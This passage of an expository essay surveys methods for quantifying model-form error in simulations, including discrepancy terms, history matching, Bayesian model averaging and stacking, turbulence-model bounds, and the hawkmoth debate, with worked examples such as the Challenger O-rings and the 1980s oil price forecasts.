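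For the simple machine, the estimate of β depends on what the engineer assumes about the model's error, even with unlimited data. Assuming that the average error is zero between efforts of 0 and 4 gives a β of 0.575. The true average over that range is about −0.15, and an engineer who knew this would get 0.65. Assuming instead that the average error is zero between 0 and 0.5 gives 0.639, because the straight line is nearly correct there. All three assumptions fit the data perfectly, so more data would not help the engineer choose between them.

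Li and Xiong report that their method accurately predicted how mirrors used in chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in the training data, and did much better than existing methods. They attribute this to more accurate physical parameters. That is plausible for a system whose remaining error stays small or regular outside the tested range, but the simple machine is a reason not to rely on such extrapolation in general.

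When data are scarce, statisticians sometimes ask the model's builders about its errors. The procedure in mogp-emulator's documentation starts with a list of the main ways to improve the model, such as using a better solution method or adding a physical process that it ignores. The expert then estimates how much each improvement would change the output. If three independent improvements would typically change a predicted temperature by 3, 2 and 1 degrees, the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 4 + 1), or about 3.7 degrees. This uses the builders' knowledge well, but the list cannot include an omission that none of them has noticed.

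### Experiments on the simulator

Some of these estimates need not rely on an expert's guess. Goldstein and colleagues divide the discrepancy into two parts by how someone could learn about it. Internal discrepancy is the part that modellers can assess by experimenting on the simulator, for example by using a finer grid, letting a constant vary over time or changing the starting conditions. External discrepancy is everything else, including processes that the modellers know they have left out and gaps in their understanding. It also includes whatever they had no time to test on the simulator, so the boundary between the two parts depends partly on the budget.

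Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run the simulator with many different parameter settings, and discard those whose output is too far from the observations even after a generous allowance for error.
2. Take one of the remaining settings, change features that the simulator normally holds fixed, and run it many times. The modeller decides how large a change is plausible.
3. Record the average shift in each output, its spread, and how the changes in different outputs are correlated.
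4. Repeat this for other settings. If the results differ, fit a formula to show how they vary with the parameters.
5. Add an allowance for external discrepancy, based on judgement.
6. Use the new total to discard more settings, or to make a forecast.

Statisticians call the first step history matching. It compares the gap between model and observation with the combined uncertainty:

implausibility = |observation − model output| / √(discrepancy variance + measurement variance).

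Goldstein and colleagues discard a setting if its implausibility exceeds 3 for any output. Suppose a run gives a population of 4,000 animals and observers count 4,600, with a measurement error of 50. With no allowance for discrepancy, the implausibility is 600 divided by 50, or 12, so they would discard the setting. If the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 15 percent of the model's output, or 600 animals, the implausibility is about 1, so they would keep it. An analyst who ignores the discrepancy can therefore reject a useful model.

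The team demonstrated the procedure on a standard model of predators and prey. Its three parameters set how fast the prey reproduce, how strongly the species interact and how fast the predators die. In the model, both populations peak repeatedly, and the task was to predict the second peak from observations of the first. The team ran the model with 750 parameter settings and kept 60 of them using the 15 percent allowance.

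The team then ran the model 200 times at a single setting, varying both the starting populations and the three rates. The starting populations, normally fixed at 2,000 prey and 800 predators, varied with a standard deviation of 40, and the rates rose and fell by a few percent in a seasonal cycle. The team also varied each feature separately in sets of 50 runs. The starting populations caused most of the early variation, and the changing rates were sometimes the largest source later on. The total, including 2 percent of the output for external discrepancy, was well below 15 percent. When the team repeated the experiment at the other 59 settings, the results varied so much that a single average would have been misleading.

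The correlations were useful for forecasting because an error in the height or timing of the first peak usually came with a related error in the second. Suppose the errors in the two peak heights each have a standard deviation of 100 animals and a correlation of 0.8. If the first peak is 100 animals lower than predicted, the forecast for the second should fall by 80, and its standard deviation shrinks from 100 to 60. Goldstein and colleagues corrected the forecasts this way for all 60 settings, which moved them closer to the actual second peak and made them more precise. A further round of history matching made them more precise still. The corrections rely on the simulator's dynamics, which are a better basis for extrapolation than a line through past validation errors.

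The "real" populations in this test came from a more complicated simulation, which started with 1,910 prey and 710 predators, varied its rates by up to 5 percent over time, and made births and deaths random. The team's experiments also varied the starting populations and the rates, but with a different formula for the seasonal change. The example therefore shows that the method works when modellers correctly suspect what their model leaves out. If a disease had struck the prey after the first peak, none of the 200 runs would have included it, and only the 2 percent allowance could have accounted for it.

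According to Goldstein and colleagues, their approach avoids confounding between the model and its discrepancy because they assess each source of uncertainty separately. This is true in that they do not use the same observations to determine both, but the size of the external part of the discrepancy therefore depends entirely on judgement.

### A better model that nobody has built

Goldstein and Rougier (2006) had already raised a more basic objection to adding an independent error to a model's output, in *Reified Bayesian Modelling and Inference for Physical Systems*. They imagine an improved version of a simulator, perhaps with a finer grid. A modeller who assumes an independent error for the current simulator should presumably assume one for the better simulator too. But if both assumptions hold, and the current simulator adds no information once someone has the better one, then the gap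 between their best outputs must be independent of the current simulator and its best input. Few modellers would believe that, because they usually expect the results of a crude simulation to be some guide to how a better one would differ.

The idea of a single best input is also questionable. Ocean modellers must set a viscosity, a measure of how strongly a fluid resists flowing. The value that works best in a simulator can be several orders of magnitude larger than water's physical viscosity, because it also has to represent the effect of eddies. Goldstein and Rougier observe that modellers often describe such inputs as hypothetical, yet use physical knowledge to decide which values are plausible.

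They solve this by imagining a simulator so good that the modeller can't think of any further improvement with a predictable effect. They call it the reified simulator, from "reify", which means to treat an abstract idea as real. The modeller doesn't have to build it, only to describe how it would probably differ from the current simulator, and adds an independent error only to the imagined version.

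Suppose the current simulator's output rises by 2 units for each unit of x, and the modeller judges that a perfected simulator would have about the same slope, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The uncertainty from this source is then 0.2 units at x = 1 and 2 units at x = 10. It keeps growing as the prediction moves away from familiar conditions, as it should. An ordinary Gaussian process for δ has the same prior spread everywhere, so its uncertainty stops growing a few correlation lengths beyond the last measurement.

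Modellers can also make the imagined improvements more specific. Goldstein and Rougier's main example is the circulation that carries heat north through the Atlantic. They ask how much fresh water would have to move for it to shut down. The model divides the ocean into four compartments. Their analysis adds a fifth to represent parts of the circulation that the model leaves out, and considers how this would change the results.

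Goldstein and Rougier accept that there is "no prospect of even a partial validation" of the uncertainty attached to these extra simulators. An analyst can check only whether the whole set of judgements is consistent with the system's past behaviour. They still prefer this approach to assuming that the simulator is correct, which they consider unacceptable when predicting future climate, given the consequences of a mistake.

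Reification is most informative when modellers have definite ideas about what is wrong with the simulator. When an expert has none, reification can be as simple as increasing some of the variances in the simulator's statistical description, according to mogp-emulator's documentation. This at least avoids false precision, but the expert must again judge how large the increase should be.

### Moving the error inside the equations

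A correction added to the output also has practical drawbacks. It applies only to the output that someone measured. In the tank exercise, a δ learned from how far the walls moved would not have corrected the predicted stress in them. The correction can also make a small predicted concentration of a chemical negative. According to *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026), the usual method mixes the prior for the error with the estimate of the parameters, which makes it hard to assess how well the fitted model can predict.

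Some researchers therefore place the discrepancy inside the model, usually in one or more of its parameters. The model's output becomes f(x, θ + δ), where δ is now random, and calibration estimates the distribution of the parameter instead of a single best value. *Bayesian Modeling of Inconsistent Plastic Response due to Material Variability* (2018) uses this approach for the permanent deformation of metal under load. The main advantage of the approach is that an engineer can run the model with many draws from the distribution and obtain an uncertainty for any output the model can calculate, including one nobody has measured. Each run still satisfies the model's equations, such as the conservation of mass.

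Embedding also prevents the false confidence shown in O'Hagan's table. In ordinary calibration, the uncertainty about a parameter shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) points out that nobody should expect model error to disappear even with infinite data, and an embedded distribution keeps some width regardless of the number of measurements. The analyst has to choose which parameters to embed the error in, and the paper suggests making this choice rigorously by comparing how well the data support each option.

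In the metal study, the data suggested that the material itself varied, so a random parameter described the specimens fairly literally. A random β would misdescribe the simple machine, because friction takes the same amount of work every time someone applies the same effort. It would present friction, which the model leaves out, as aleatory variability.

Giving β a distribution would not solve the problem of extrapolation either. Between efforts of 0.1 and 4, the real machine's work per unit of effort falls from 0.647 to 0.542. If the distribution covers exactly this range, the model can reproduce any single measurement between those efforts. At an effort of 10, it predicts between 5.4 and 6.5 units of work, but the machine produces 4.33. Every value of β gives a straight line through the origin, so none can reproduce the bend in the machine's real curve.

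## Can a set of rival models measure what they all leave out?

An engineer who doubts a model's equations can also run several models with different equations and compare their predictions. The standard way to combine these predictions is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the true one.

Suppose there are K models, M₁ to M_K, and let D stand for the data. The probability of a future value y is then a weighted sum over the models:

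p(y | D) = Σ p(y | M_k, D) × p(M_k | D).

Bayes' theorem gives the weight of each model:

p(M_k | D) = p(D | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(D | M_j) p(M_j).

p(M_k) is the weight the analyst gives the model before seeing the data. The other factor, p(D | M_k), is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over its possible parameter values. If two models start with equal weights and the first assigns the data three times the probability that the second does, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If they predict failure probabilities of 2 and 10 percent, the weighted average is 4 percent.

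The total variance is the sum of the average variance within the models and the variance between their predicted means, as it is for an ensemble of neural networks. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) points out that an analyst who uses only the best-fitting model treats the variance between models as zero.

### Oil prices and O-rings

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University asked 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They used ten econometric models and 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth, but their report focused on a single "reference" scenario. Under that scenario the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged $39 a barrel, with an implied 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

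Draper redid the forecast for 1986 with all 12 scenarios. He gave the reference scenario a weight of 0.32 and each of the others 0.04 or 0.08, depending on how many unusual conditions it required. He weighted the ten models equally. The forum had not estimated how far the price might be from a model's forecast even if the model and the scenario were right, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25 percent of the forecast. The 90 percent range widened to $20 to $92, and the probability of a price below $14 was 1 percent. Differences between scenarios and between models each contributed about 40 percent of the variance.

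He argues that decision-makers who saw this forecast would have hedged more, since it made a price of $13 unlikely but possible. That is a fairly modest success, because the forecast widened mostly toward higher prices, away from the actual outcome. The average forecast rose to $46. The two scenarios with the highest prices, which both assumed a sudden drop in production by the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, had a combined weight of only 8 percent but accounted for more than three-quarters of the variance between scenarios. Even in the scenario that most resembled later events, the ten models' average forecast was $29.

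Draper's second case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off in January 1986 when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and engineers had reason to think the O-rings were less reliable in the cold. The forecast for the launch was 31 °F (about −1 °C), and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53 °F. Each flight had six joints, so the earlier flights provided 138 observations of whether a joint's main O-ring had eroded.

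An earlier team of statisticians had fitted one model to these data, an S-shaped logistic curve relating erosion to temperature. At 31 °F, it gave a mean erosion probability of 0.88, with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper started with six models and gave them equal weights.

| Model | Weight after the data | Mean probability of erosion at 31 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 0.28 | 0.97 |
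| Temperature, logistic curve | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Temperature, probit curve | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Temperature and leak-test pressure | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Temperature and its square | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The average was again 0.88, but the interval widened to between 0.33 and 1. Averaging nearly eliminated the last model, which some people involved in the launch decision had favoured. It also showed that five models with almost identical curves above 53 °F could give considerably different predictions at 31 °F. Launching at that temperature was unacceptably risky with either interval.

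In the discussion published with the paper, the statistician Michael Lavine asked what would happen if the shuttle kept flying in warm weather. The data would eventually show which model fitted best above 53 °F and determine its parameters precisely. The calculated uncertainty at 31 °F would then shrink to zero, although nobody would have learned anything about cold launches.

### When the truth is not on the list

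Lavine's objection applies to model averaging in general. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, distinguish problems by whether the list of models contains the truth. A problem is M-closed if one of the listed models generated the data. It is M-open if none of them did and nobody is able to write down the one that did. (In an intermediate case, called M-complete, the analyst has a true model in mind but uses simpler ones for convenience.)

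Model averaging is designed for M-closed problems, in which the true model is one of the candidates. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the common software packages assume this by default. Engineering models nearly always simplify something, so the assumption rarely holds for them.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose that two models are both false, and that one fits slightly better, by 0.01 log-likelihood units per observation. This means that it makes a typical observation about 1 percent more probable than its rival does. If they start with equal weights and have no parameters left to fit, the odds between them after n independent observations are

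odds = exp(0.01 × n).

After 100 observations, the odds in favor of the better model are only 2.7 to 1. After 1,000, they are about 22,000 to 1, which gives that model a weight of 0.99995.

The odds depend only on the difference in how well the two models fit the data, so they can be the same whether both fit well or both fit badly. Suppose the favoured model predicts a failure probability of 1 in a million, its rival predicts 1 in 100, and the odds are about 20,000 to 1. The weighted average is then about 1.5 in a million. If most failures come from a process that neither model includes, the average does not show this.

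Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, with a standard deviation of 1. The eight models on the list are bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, all the weight goes to the model centred on 3. If 100 observations average exactly 3.4, the odds in its favour over the model centred on 4 are again about 22,000 to 1. But about one in 44 samples of that size will average 3.6 or more, making the odds at least as lopsided in favour of 4. An analyst can therefore be almost certain of either model, depending on which sample they draw.

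Comparing the model with the data would reveal the mistake, because an average of 3.4 from 100 observations is four standard errors from 3. Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng made this point in the discussion of Draper's paper. Checking a model's fit is separate from averaging, and an analyst should also do it for the combined model. Such a check works only where there are data, so it would not have helped at 31 °F.

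Model averaging can perform badly even when the true model is among the candidates. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) notes that the M-closed assumption also requires the right prior for each model's parameters, and these priors can have a surprisingly large effect. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a parameter almost certainly lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst widens its prior from a scale of 10 to 100. The model's fitted value and predictions hardly change, but its posterior odds fall by a factor of about ten. In one of their simulations, the true model was among 15 candidates, and model averaging still performed badly with the largest samples because of the parameter priors.

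### More models, or different weights

Adding models to the list helps less than one might expect. Draper considers a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes. A model of it is any assignment of probabilities to the 1,024 possible sequences, so the space of all models has 1,023 dimensions. Ten observations are too few to identify one model in that space, so the analyst has to rule out almost all conceivable models in advance.

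Near-duplicate models can also make the combined limits too narrow. John Tukey, also in the discussion, imagined combining one model that has wide limits with either three or 12 that have narrow limits, all consistent with the data. The combined limits are narrower with 12, though the extra models may add no evidence. In the Challenger analysis, three similar curves received 87 percent of the weight. Draper agreed that an analyst should drop duplicates or make them share one model's prior weight. David Cox had reported the results of 11 models of the AIDS epidemic in England and Wales in 1988, with two pages on their merits. He questioned where prior probabilities for those models would have come from.

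Yao and colleagues recommend a different way of setting the weights, called stacking. It leaves out each observation in turn, fits every model to the rest, and looks for the blend that predicts the missing observations best:

choose weights w_k to maximise Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | all other data, M_k).

In the bell-curve example, with plenty of data, stacking puts roughly 60 percent of the weight on the model centred on 3 and 40 percent on the one centred on 4. The blend has about the right average but is slightly too wide. Adding a copy of a model does not change the result, because the copy makes no new blends possible. In a simulation where the outcome depended on 15 variables and each model included only one, stacking generally predicted better than the alternatives.

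Stacking is the better choice when the true model is missing from the list and the new cases resemble the old ones. But the left-out observations come from the same conditions as the rest, so the weights reflect accuracy only in those conditions. A blend can also only combine the predictions of its models, so if every model of the simple machine is a straight line through the origin, the blend's average prediction is one too.

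Tukey preferred to use models as challenges that mark the limits of what is reasonable. An analyst would discard those that clearly conflict with the data and use the most cautious of the rest. Draper likewise advised "staking out the corners in model space", which means adding models that fit the data but make different predictions. Both treat the choice of models as a design problem.

### Pushing turbulence to its limits

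Engineers who simulate turbulent air or water have a good reason to build a set of rival models. They know the equations of the flow, but computing every eddy around an aircraft or in a pipe would take too long, so they usually solve for the average flow alone. The eddies still affect the average through quantities called Reynolds stresses, which are averages of products of velocity fluctuations. A turbulence model estimates these stresses from the average flow, and its formula is a major source of model-form uncertainty.

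The stresses at any point can be pictured as an ellipsoid. Its size represents the energy of the fluctuations, its shape represents how that energy is divided among three directions, and its orientation represents those directions. The possible shapes are limited because no direction can have negative energy. At the three extremes, the energy is all in one direction, split equally between two, or split equally among all three.

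Emory, Larsson and Iaccarino used these limits to construct alternative models. *Quantification of Model Uncertainty in RANS Simulations* (2018), a review, explains how the method moves the modelled stresses towards each extreme. For the shape, the rule is

new shape = modelled shape + s × (extreme shape − modelled shape),

where s runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a move all the way to the extreme. The engineer then solves the flow again with the altered stresses. *A return to eddy viscosity model for epistemic UQ in RANS closures* (2017) describes using three extra runs, one for each extreme, to put bounds on the quantity of interest.

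Iaccarino, Mishra and Ghili (2017), in *Eigenspace perturbations for uncertainty estimation of single-point turbulence closures*, tested what happens if only the shape changes. One test was flow over a backward-facing step, where a channel suddenly widens and the flow separates from the wall. They compared the resulting bounds with an earlier simulation that computed the eddies directly. For friction along the bottom wall, the bounds contained that simulation's result essentially nowhere.

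The bounds failed because they left out the ellipsoid's orientation. Many turbulence models assume that the ellipsoid lines up with the directions in which the average flow is stretching, an assumption known to be false where a flow separates. Iaccarino and colleagues therefore also turned the ellipsoid to the two orientations at which the most and the least energy passes from the average flow into the eddies. Turning a sphere changes nothing, so five runs cover all the combinations. The new bounds contained the detailed friction values at most locations. In comparisons with experiments on a widening duct and the jet from an aircraft nozzle, they also covered much of the model's error.

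The wider set still omits some errors. Iaccarino and colleagues did not vary the energy of the fluctuations, because that would have required coefficients they could not justify without more data. They also did not vary how turbulence carries energy from place to place. In addition, an extreme stress need not produce an extreme result. *Applicability of machine learning in uncertainty quantification of turbulence models* (2022) warns that, because the flow equations are non-linear, it is far from obvious that the three limiting shapes are the right targets.

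The bounds have no probabilities attached either. *An uncertainty estimation module for turbulence model predictions in SU2* (2018), which describes the method in a flow-simulation program, calls them "explicitly deterministic". Engineers can still combine them with other uncertainties. Emory did so for HyShot II, an experimental hypersonic engine, in *Estimating model-form uncertainty in Reynolds-averaged navier-stokes closures* (2014), and compared how much each source of uncertainty contributed.

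### Randomising a reduced model

A second way to build a set of models starts with a simulation that is too slow to run many times. Engineers run the full model a few times and save snapshots of its state, such as the displacement of every point in a structure. They then find a few patterns that can be combined to approximate the snapshots, and solve the model's equations using only combinations of those patterns. The set of all such combinations is a subspace.

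*Nonparametric Stochastic Subspaces via the Bootstrap Method for Characterizing Model Error* makes the patterns random:

1. Draw a fixed number of snapshots at random, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate the patterns from this sample and solve the reduced model with them.
3. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the solutions as the error band.

Drawing fewer snapshots at a time gives more varied patterns and a wider band. The method sets the number of snapshots per draw so that the random solutions differ from a reference prediction by about as much as the observations do.

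In a test on a large space structure under a sudden load, the full model took 38 minutes per run and the reduced model took 0.2 seconds. The researchers tuned the method on the velocity at one critical point. The 95 percent band then contained 95.6 percent of the full model's velocities at that point and 97.1 percent of its displacements, but only 87.1 percent of its accelerations. It is useful that the band covered most of the accelerations, which played no part in the tuning, but they fell outside it more than twice as often as they should have. The researchers compared the reduced model with the full model, so the errors came from simplifying the calculation, not from missing physics.

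Another test did involve wrong equations. The researchers altered the stiffness of a simulated structure by 15 percent, took noisy readings at 19 places, and treated these as experimental data. The band contained 95.0 percent of the true displacements. However, the snapshots came from 100 versions of the model with similarly altered stiffness, so the set already contained the right kind of error and the method only had to estimate its size. Every random pattern is a combination of the snapshots, so the band can't include a movement that appears in none of them.

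### Absent from the error bar

William Fauriat generalizes this limitation in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*. He argues that what an analysis leaves out does not widen its error bars, because "it does not appear at all". The article is a review essay that presents no new evidence, and Fauriat generated its prose with a language model.

Every analysis works with a finite list of variables and models. A confidence interval depends on the assumed model, a sensitivity analysis varies only what is on the list, and model averaging covers only the listed models. Any procedure for improving the list also has to start from assumptions. Fauriat uses Bertrand Russell's example of a bird that is fed every morning. A turkey that learns from experience is most confident of being fed on the morning of its slaughter, which it could not have predicted from its past feedings.

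Bayesian model averaging cannot account for a model left out of the set, because a model with a prior weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever the data. Similarly, turbulence bounds that varied only the shape of the Reynolds stress tensor did not widen to allow for errors in its orientation.

A variable that every model omits can still contribute to the error bar. Suppose the temperature in a factory affects the length of its parts, but nobody records it. If the temperature varied while inspectors were measuring the parts, its effect is part of the scatter and widens the error bar. The effect is missing only if the temperature stayed constant during the measurements and changes later. An omitted variable is therefore most dangerous when a prediction concerns new conditions.

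Fauriat's Challenger example is also less clear than he suggests. He writes that the engineers' models gave too little prominence to the effect of temperature outside the tested range, but according to Draper, engineers and managers discussed that effect the night before the launch. Temperature was missing from some people's models, and anyone who asked could have learned of the disagreement.

### Disagreement and past surprises

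In reply to Fauriat, the Challenger example suggests that disagreement between models is a useful warning even if it doesn't measure the error. When two models give different predictions, at least one is wrong. The O-ring models agreed where there were data and diverged where there were none. The turbulence bounds were narrow away from the wall, where the standard model was accurate, and wide in much of the region where it was inaccurate. An engineer could use such a pattern to decide where to run the next experiment.

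Agreement among rival models is weaker evidence, because they can share an error, as the networks in an ensemble can. If ten models share an error of 3 units, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, averaging them reduces that standard deviation to about 0.3 units but leaves the shared error at 3. Climate models can have this problem because research groups borrow methods and approximations from one another.

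A second reply is that forecasters can allow for surprises without knowing what they will be, by looking at how wrong earlier forecasts were. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared stated uncertainties with actual errors in repeated physical measurements, national population projections and forecasts for the American energy sector. He then used these records to set the slope of an exponential curve for the chance of a large error. If, for illustration, the chance of an error larger than t stated standard deviations is exp(−t), an error of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 150, compared with about 1 in 1.7 million under a normal distribution.

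Physicists can make a similar allowance when they combine experiments. Draper notes that every 20 years or so they accepted a new value for the speed of light that was inconsistent with the uncertainty stated for the old one. To allow for such errors, they can include an unknown bias for each experiment. If five laboratories each state an uncertainty of 1 unit, the usual formula gives their average an uncertainty of about 0.45. But if their results have a standard deviation of 3 units, the laboratories must have unknown biases, and the uncertainty of the average should be about 1.3. That larger figure still omits any bias that all five share.

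Forecasters can test their own methods in the same way. Draper suggests choosing past dates, forecasting from each as if it were the present, and adjusting the weights of the models until the stated uncertainties match the errors. He does not think this covers everything, and asks how much probability an oil forecaster should have reserved, several years in advance, for something like the OPEC embargo of 1973. The forecaster could set aside a little for "other", but Draper sees no way to decide how much, or which prices to assign it to.

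An allowance based on past errors therefore requires a record of similar forecasts. Demographers can compare decades of old projections with later censuses and count how often the population fell outside the stated range. Designers of a new kind of machine have no such record, so they have to judge which older machines are similar enough to use instead.

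## Does a nearly correct model give nearly correct predictions?

Designers with no record of similar forecasts may reason that a model with nearly correct equations should give nearly correct predictions. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call this the closeness-to-goodness link and argue that it fails for many of the models scientists use. Their critics think they have generalised from an unusual case. Whether the link holds depends largely on how much the system magnifies or damps small errors.

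### How fast a small error can grow

Many models give a system's rate of change, such as how quickly a hot object cools at its current temperature. A forecast from such a model can go wrong because the starting state is slightly wrong or because the equations give a slightly wrong rate. An error in the starting state enters the forecast only once, while wrong equations introduce new error at every moment.

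Suppose the model's rate is wrong by at most ε. Let L be the sensitivity of the dynamics, which means that two states a distance d apart separate at a rate of at most L × d. Even if the forecast starts from exactly the right state, the gap between forecast and reality can then grow at a rate of up to Ld + ε. Solving for the gap after time T gives a standard worst-case bound:

deviation ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

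With ε = 0.000001 and L = 1, the bound is 0.022 at T = 10 and 485 at T = 20. Making the equations ten times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 2.3 units of time. A starting error of 0.000001 with perfect equations has almost the same worst case, because it can grow by a factor of e^(LT).

Some systems reach this bound. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size, and the model adds a spurious 0.000001 to that rate, the forecast will be off by about 485 at T = 20. That error may not matter, because a quantity that started at 1 will by then be about 485 million. Error growth does more harm when the system stays within a limited range while small errors keep growing, as in chaotic systems.

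In other systems, the error stays far below the bound. If a quantity shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, L is still 1 and the bound at T = 20 is still 485, but with the same error in the rate, the forecast is never off by more than 0.000001. Similarly, if the gap between a cup of coffee and room temperature shrinks by a tenth each minute, and the model's rate is wrong by 0.01 degrees per minute, the forecast error levels off at about 0.1 degrees. The error can't exceed the bound, but it can be much smaller, so a large bound doesn't show that a forecast is bad.

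### Fish in a pond

Frigg and colleagues use a thought experiment about fish that breed quickly in a pond. Let x be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster uses the logistic map, a well-known equation that gives next week's density as

y = 4x(1 − x).

The pond follows a slightly different law. With the setting Frigg and colleagues chose, their formula for it simplifies to y − 0.02y(1 − y). Starting from the same density, the two laws give densities that differ by at most 0.005 after one week.

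The table shows the true pond's density, starting from 0.3, and two forecasts of it. One forecast uses the true law but starts from a slightly wrong density, and the other starts from the right density but uses the logistic map.

| Week | True pond | True law, wrong start | Logistic map, right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
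| 8 | 0.345 | 0.621 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.223 | 0.043 |

Both forecasts are good for about a month and useless by week 10. The logistic map roughly doubles a small gap each week, on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to cover most of the possible range in seven or eight weeks. Errors can compound in the same way in a safety proof that allows a small model error at each step.

A forecaster who is unsure of the starting density can run the model from many plausible densities and report how often each result occurs. If the law is right, these probabilities are as informative as the measurements allow. Frigg and colleagues tested whether this also works when the law is only nearly right. They took 1,024 starting densities consistent with a measurement, ran them under both laws, and counted how many of the resulting densities fell into each of 32 bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly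 well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then the forecaster was giving high probabilities to densities that would not occur and very low probabilities to the density that did.

They repeated the test with 2,048 sets of starting densities and measured the mismatch by relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to the true one, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is zero when the distributions agree and could reach about 10.4 in this test. At eight weeks, the model's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the mismatch was 7 or more, so large mismatches like the original pair's 8.2 were common.

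Even the four-week forecasts were risky to act on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead and sets its odds from the logistic map. A winning £1 bet on an outcome with a model probability of 0.1 returns £10. Nine gamblers, who know no more than the casino, start with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their money on outcomes whose model probability lies in a chosen range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least £10,000. When they repeated the game with 2,048 sets of starting densities, most casinos with £1 million in capital failed within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40.

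The casino loses because small errors in small probabilities are expensive. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and the true figure is 0.01, a £1 bet at the model's odds returns £10 on average. An insurer who sets premiums from a model runs the same risk.

In a nonlinear model, effects are not proportional to their causes. Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest structural error in such a model compromises its ability to give probabilities that people can use for decisions. They also doubt that averaging over rival models would solve the problem, because nobody can define the set of all possible models or assign each a non-arbitrary probability.

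Their tentative remedy is for the casino to treat every outcome as having a probability of at least 0.2. It then never pays more than five times the stake, and none of the nine gamblers profits. An event with a model probability of 0.95 keeps that probability, while the probability of its opposite rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The two add up to more than one, like the upper ends of the ranges in a p-box. This protects the casino by making its forecasts much vaguer.

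### How typical is the pond?

The butterfly effect is the popular name for sensitivity to the starting state. The climate scientist Erica Thompson introduced the term "hawkmoth effect" for sensitivity to a model's equations. Thompson and Smith's *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* defines it as structural instability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its trajectories only a little.

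Frigg and colleagues use this idea to extend their argument beyond their fish example. They cite the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1966 result that some systems cannot be approximated by a structurally stable one. They want anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model to show that the model is structurally stable, although they acknowledge that their general argument is plausible but not proven.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, treat this as an argument by analogy and judge most of its claims overstated. They argue that a great many climate-modelling projects differ from the example in ways that affect the conclusion.

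Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) point out in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that a system can lack structural stability without being hard to predict, because a single nearby model with a different pattern of trajectories is enough to violate the definition. That difference need not mean a large error.

A model can be structurally unstable and still predict accurately for a limited time. A pendulum without friction swings forever, but with any friction it eventually stops, so the frictionless model is not structurally stable. Yet if friction reduces the amplitude by a millionth with each swing, the model's error in amplitude after 100 swings is only about 0.01 percent. Requiring forecasters to prove structural stability would needlessly rule out this model.

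The logistic map does not meet the standard definition, which requires that each state have only one possible predecessor, because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. Nabergall and colleagues therefore think the pond example can't illustrate the theorems that are supposed to generalise it.

They also object to how Frigg and colleagues measure closeness. They prove that a modeller can blend a little of any other bounded rule into an equation and keep the one-step difference as small as desired. Some equations that are close in this sense give forecasts that soon diverge, while others give forecasts that stay together indefinitely. Two equations can also have similar outputs but different slopes or numbers of peaks. Which kind of closeness matters depends on what the forecast is for.

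Nabergall and colleagues are less convincing when they call the altered law "weirdly concocted". They show that its extra terms become large outside the range from 0 to 1, where no fish density can be. Within that range, the two curves have similar outputs, and their slopes, which run from −4 to 4, differ by at most 0.08. A much plainer alteration also spoils the forecast, because the pond magnifies any error unusually quickly. Replacing the 4 in the logistic map with 3.98 changes one week's result by at most 0.005, but from a start of 0.3 it changes the density in week six from 0.32 to 0.64.

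The example therefore shows that a small structural error can ruin a probability forecast, but not how often this happens in other systems. There is no natural way to measure the space of possible equations, so nobody can calculate what share of the models close to a given one give badly wrong predictions. In their reply, *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms, but they state the claim for models whose dynamics are structurally unstable. This is narrower than the 2014 claim about any nonlinear model with the slightest error.

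Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error sometimes matters more than error in the starting state, and that it dominates the growth of error in weather forecasts. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, a European centre's set of simulations predicted the landfall very accurately, while an American centre's predicted that the storm would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues describe the structural differences between the two models as small. But they say modellers find that such sensitivity to small structural differences is the exception, and they want evidence for it in each case.

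### Averages and cycles

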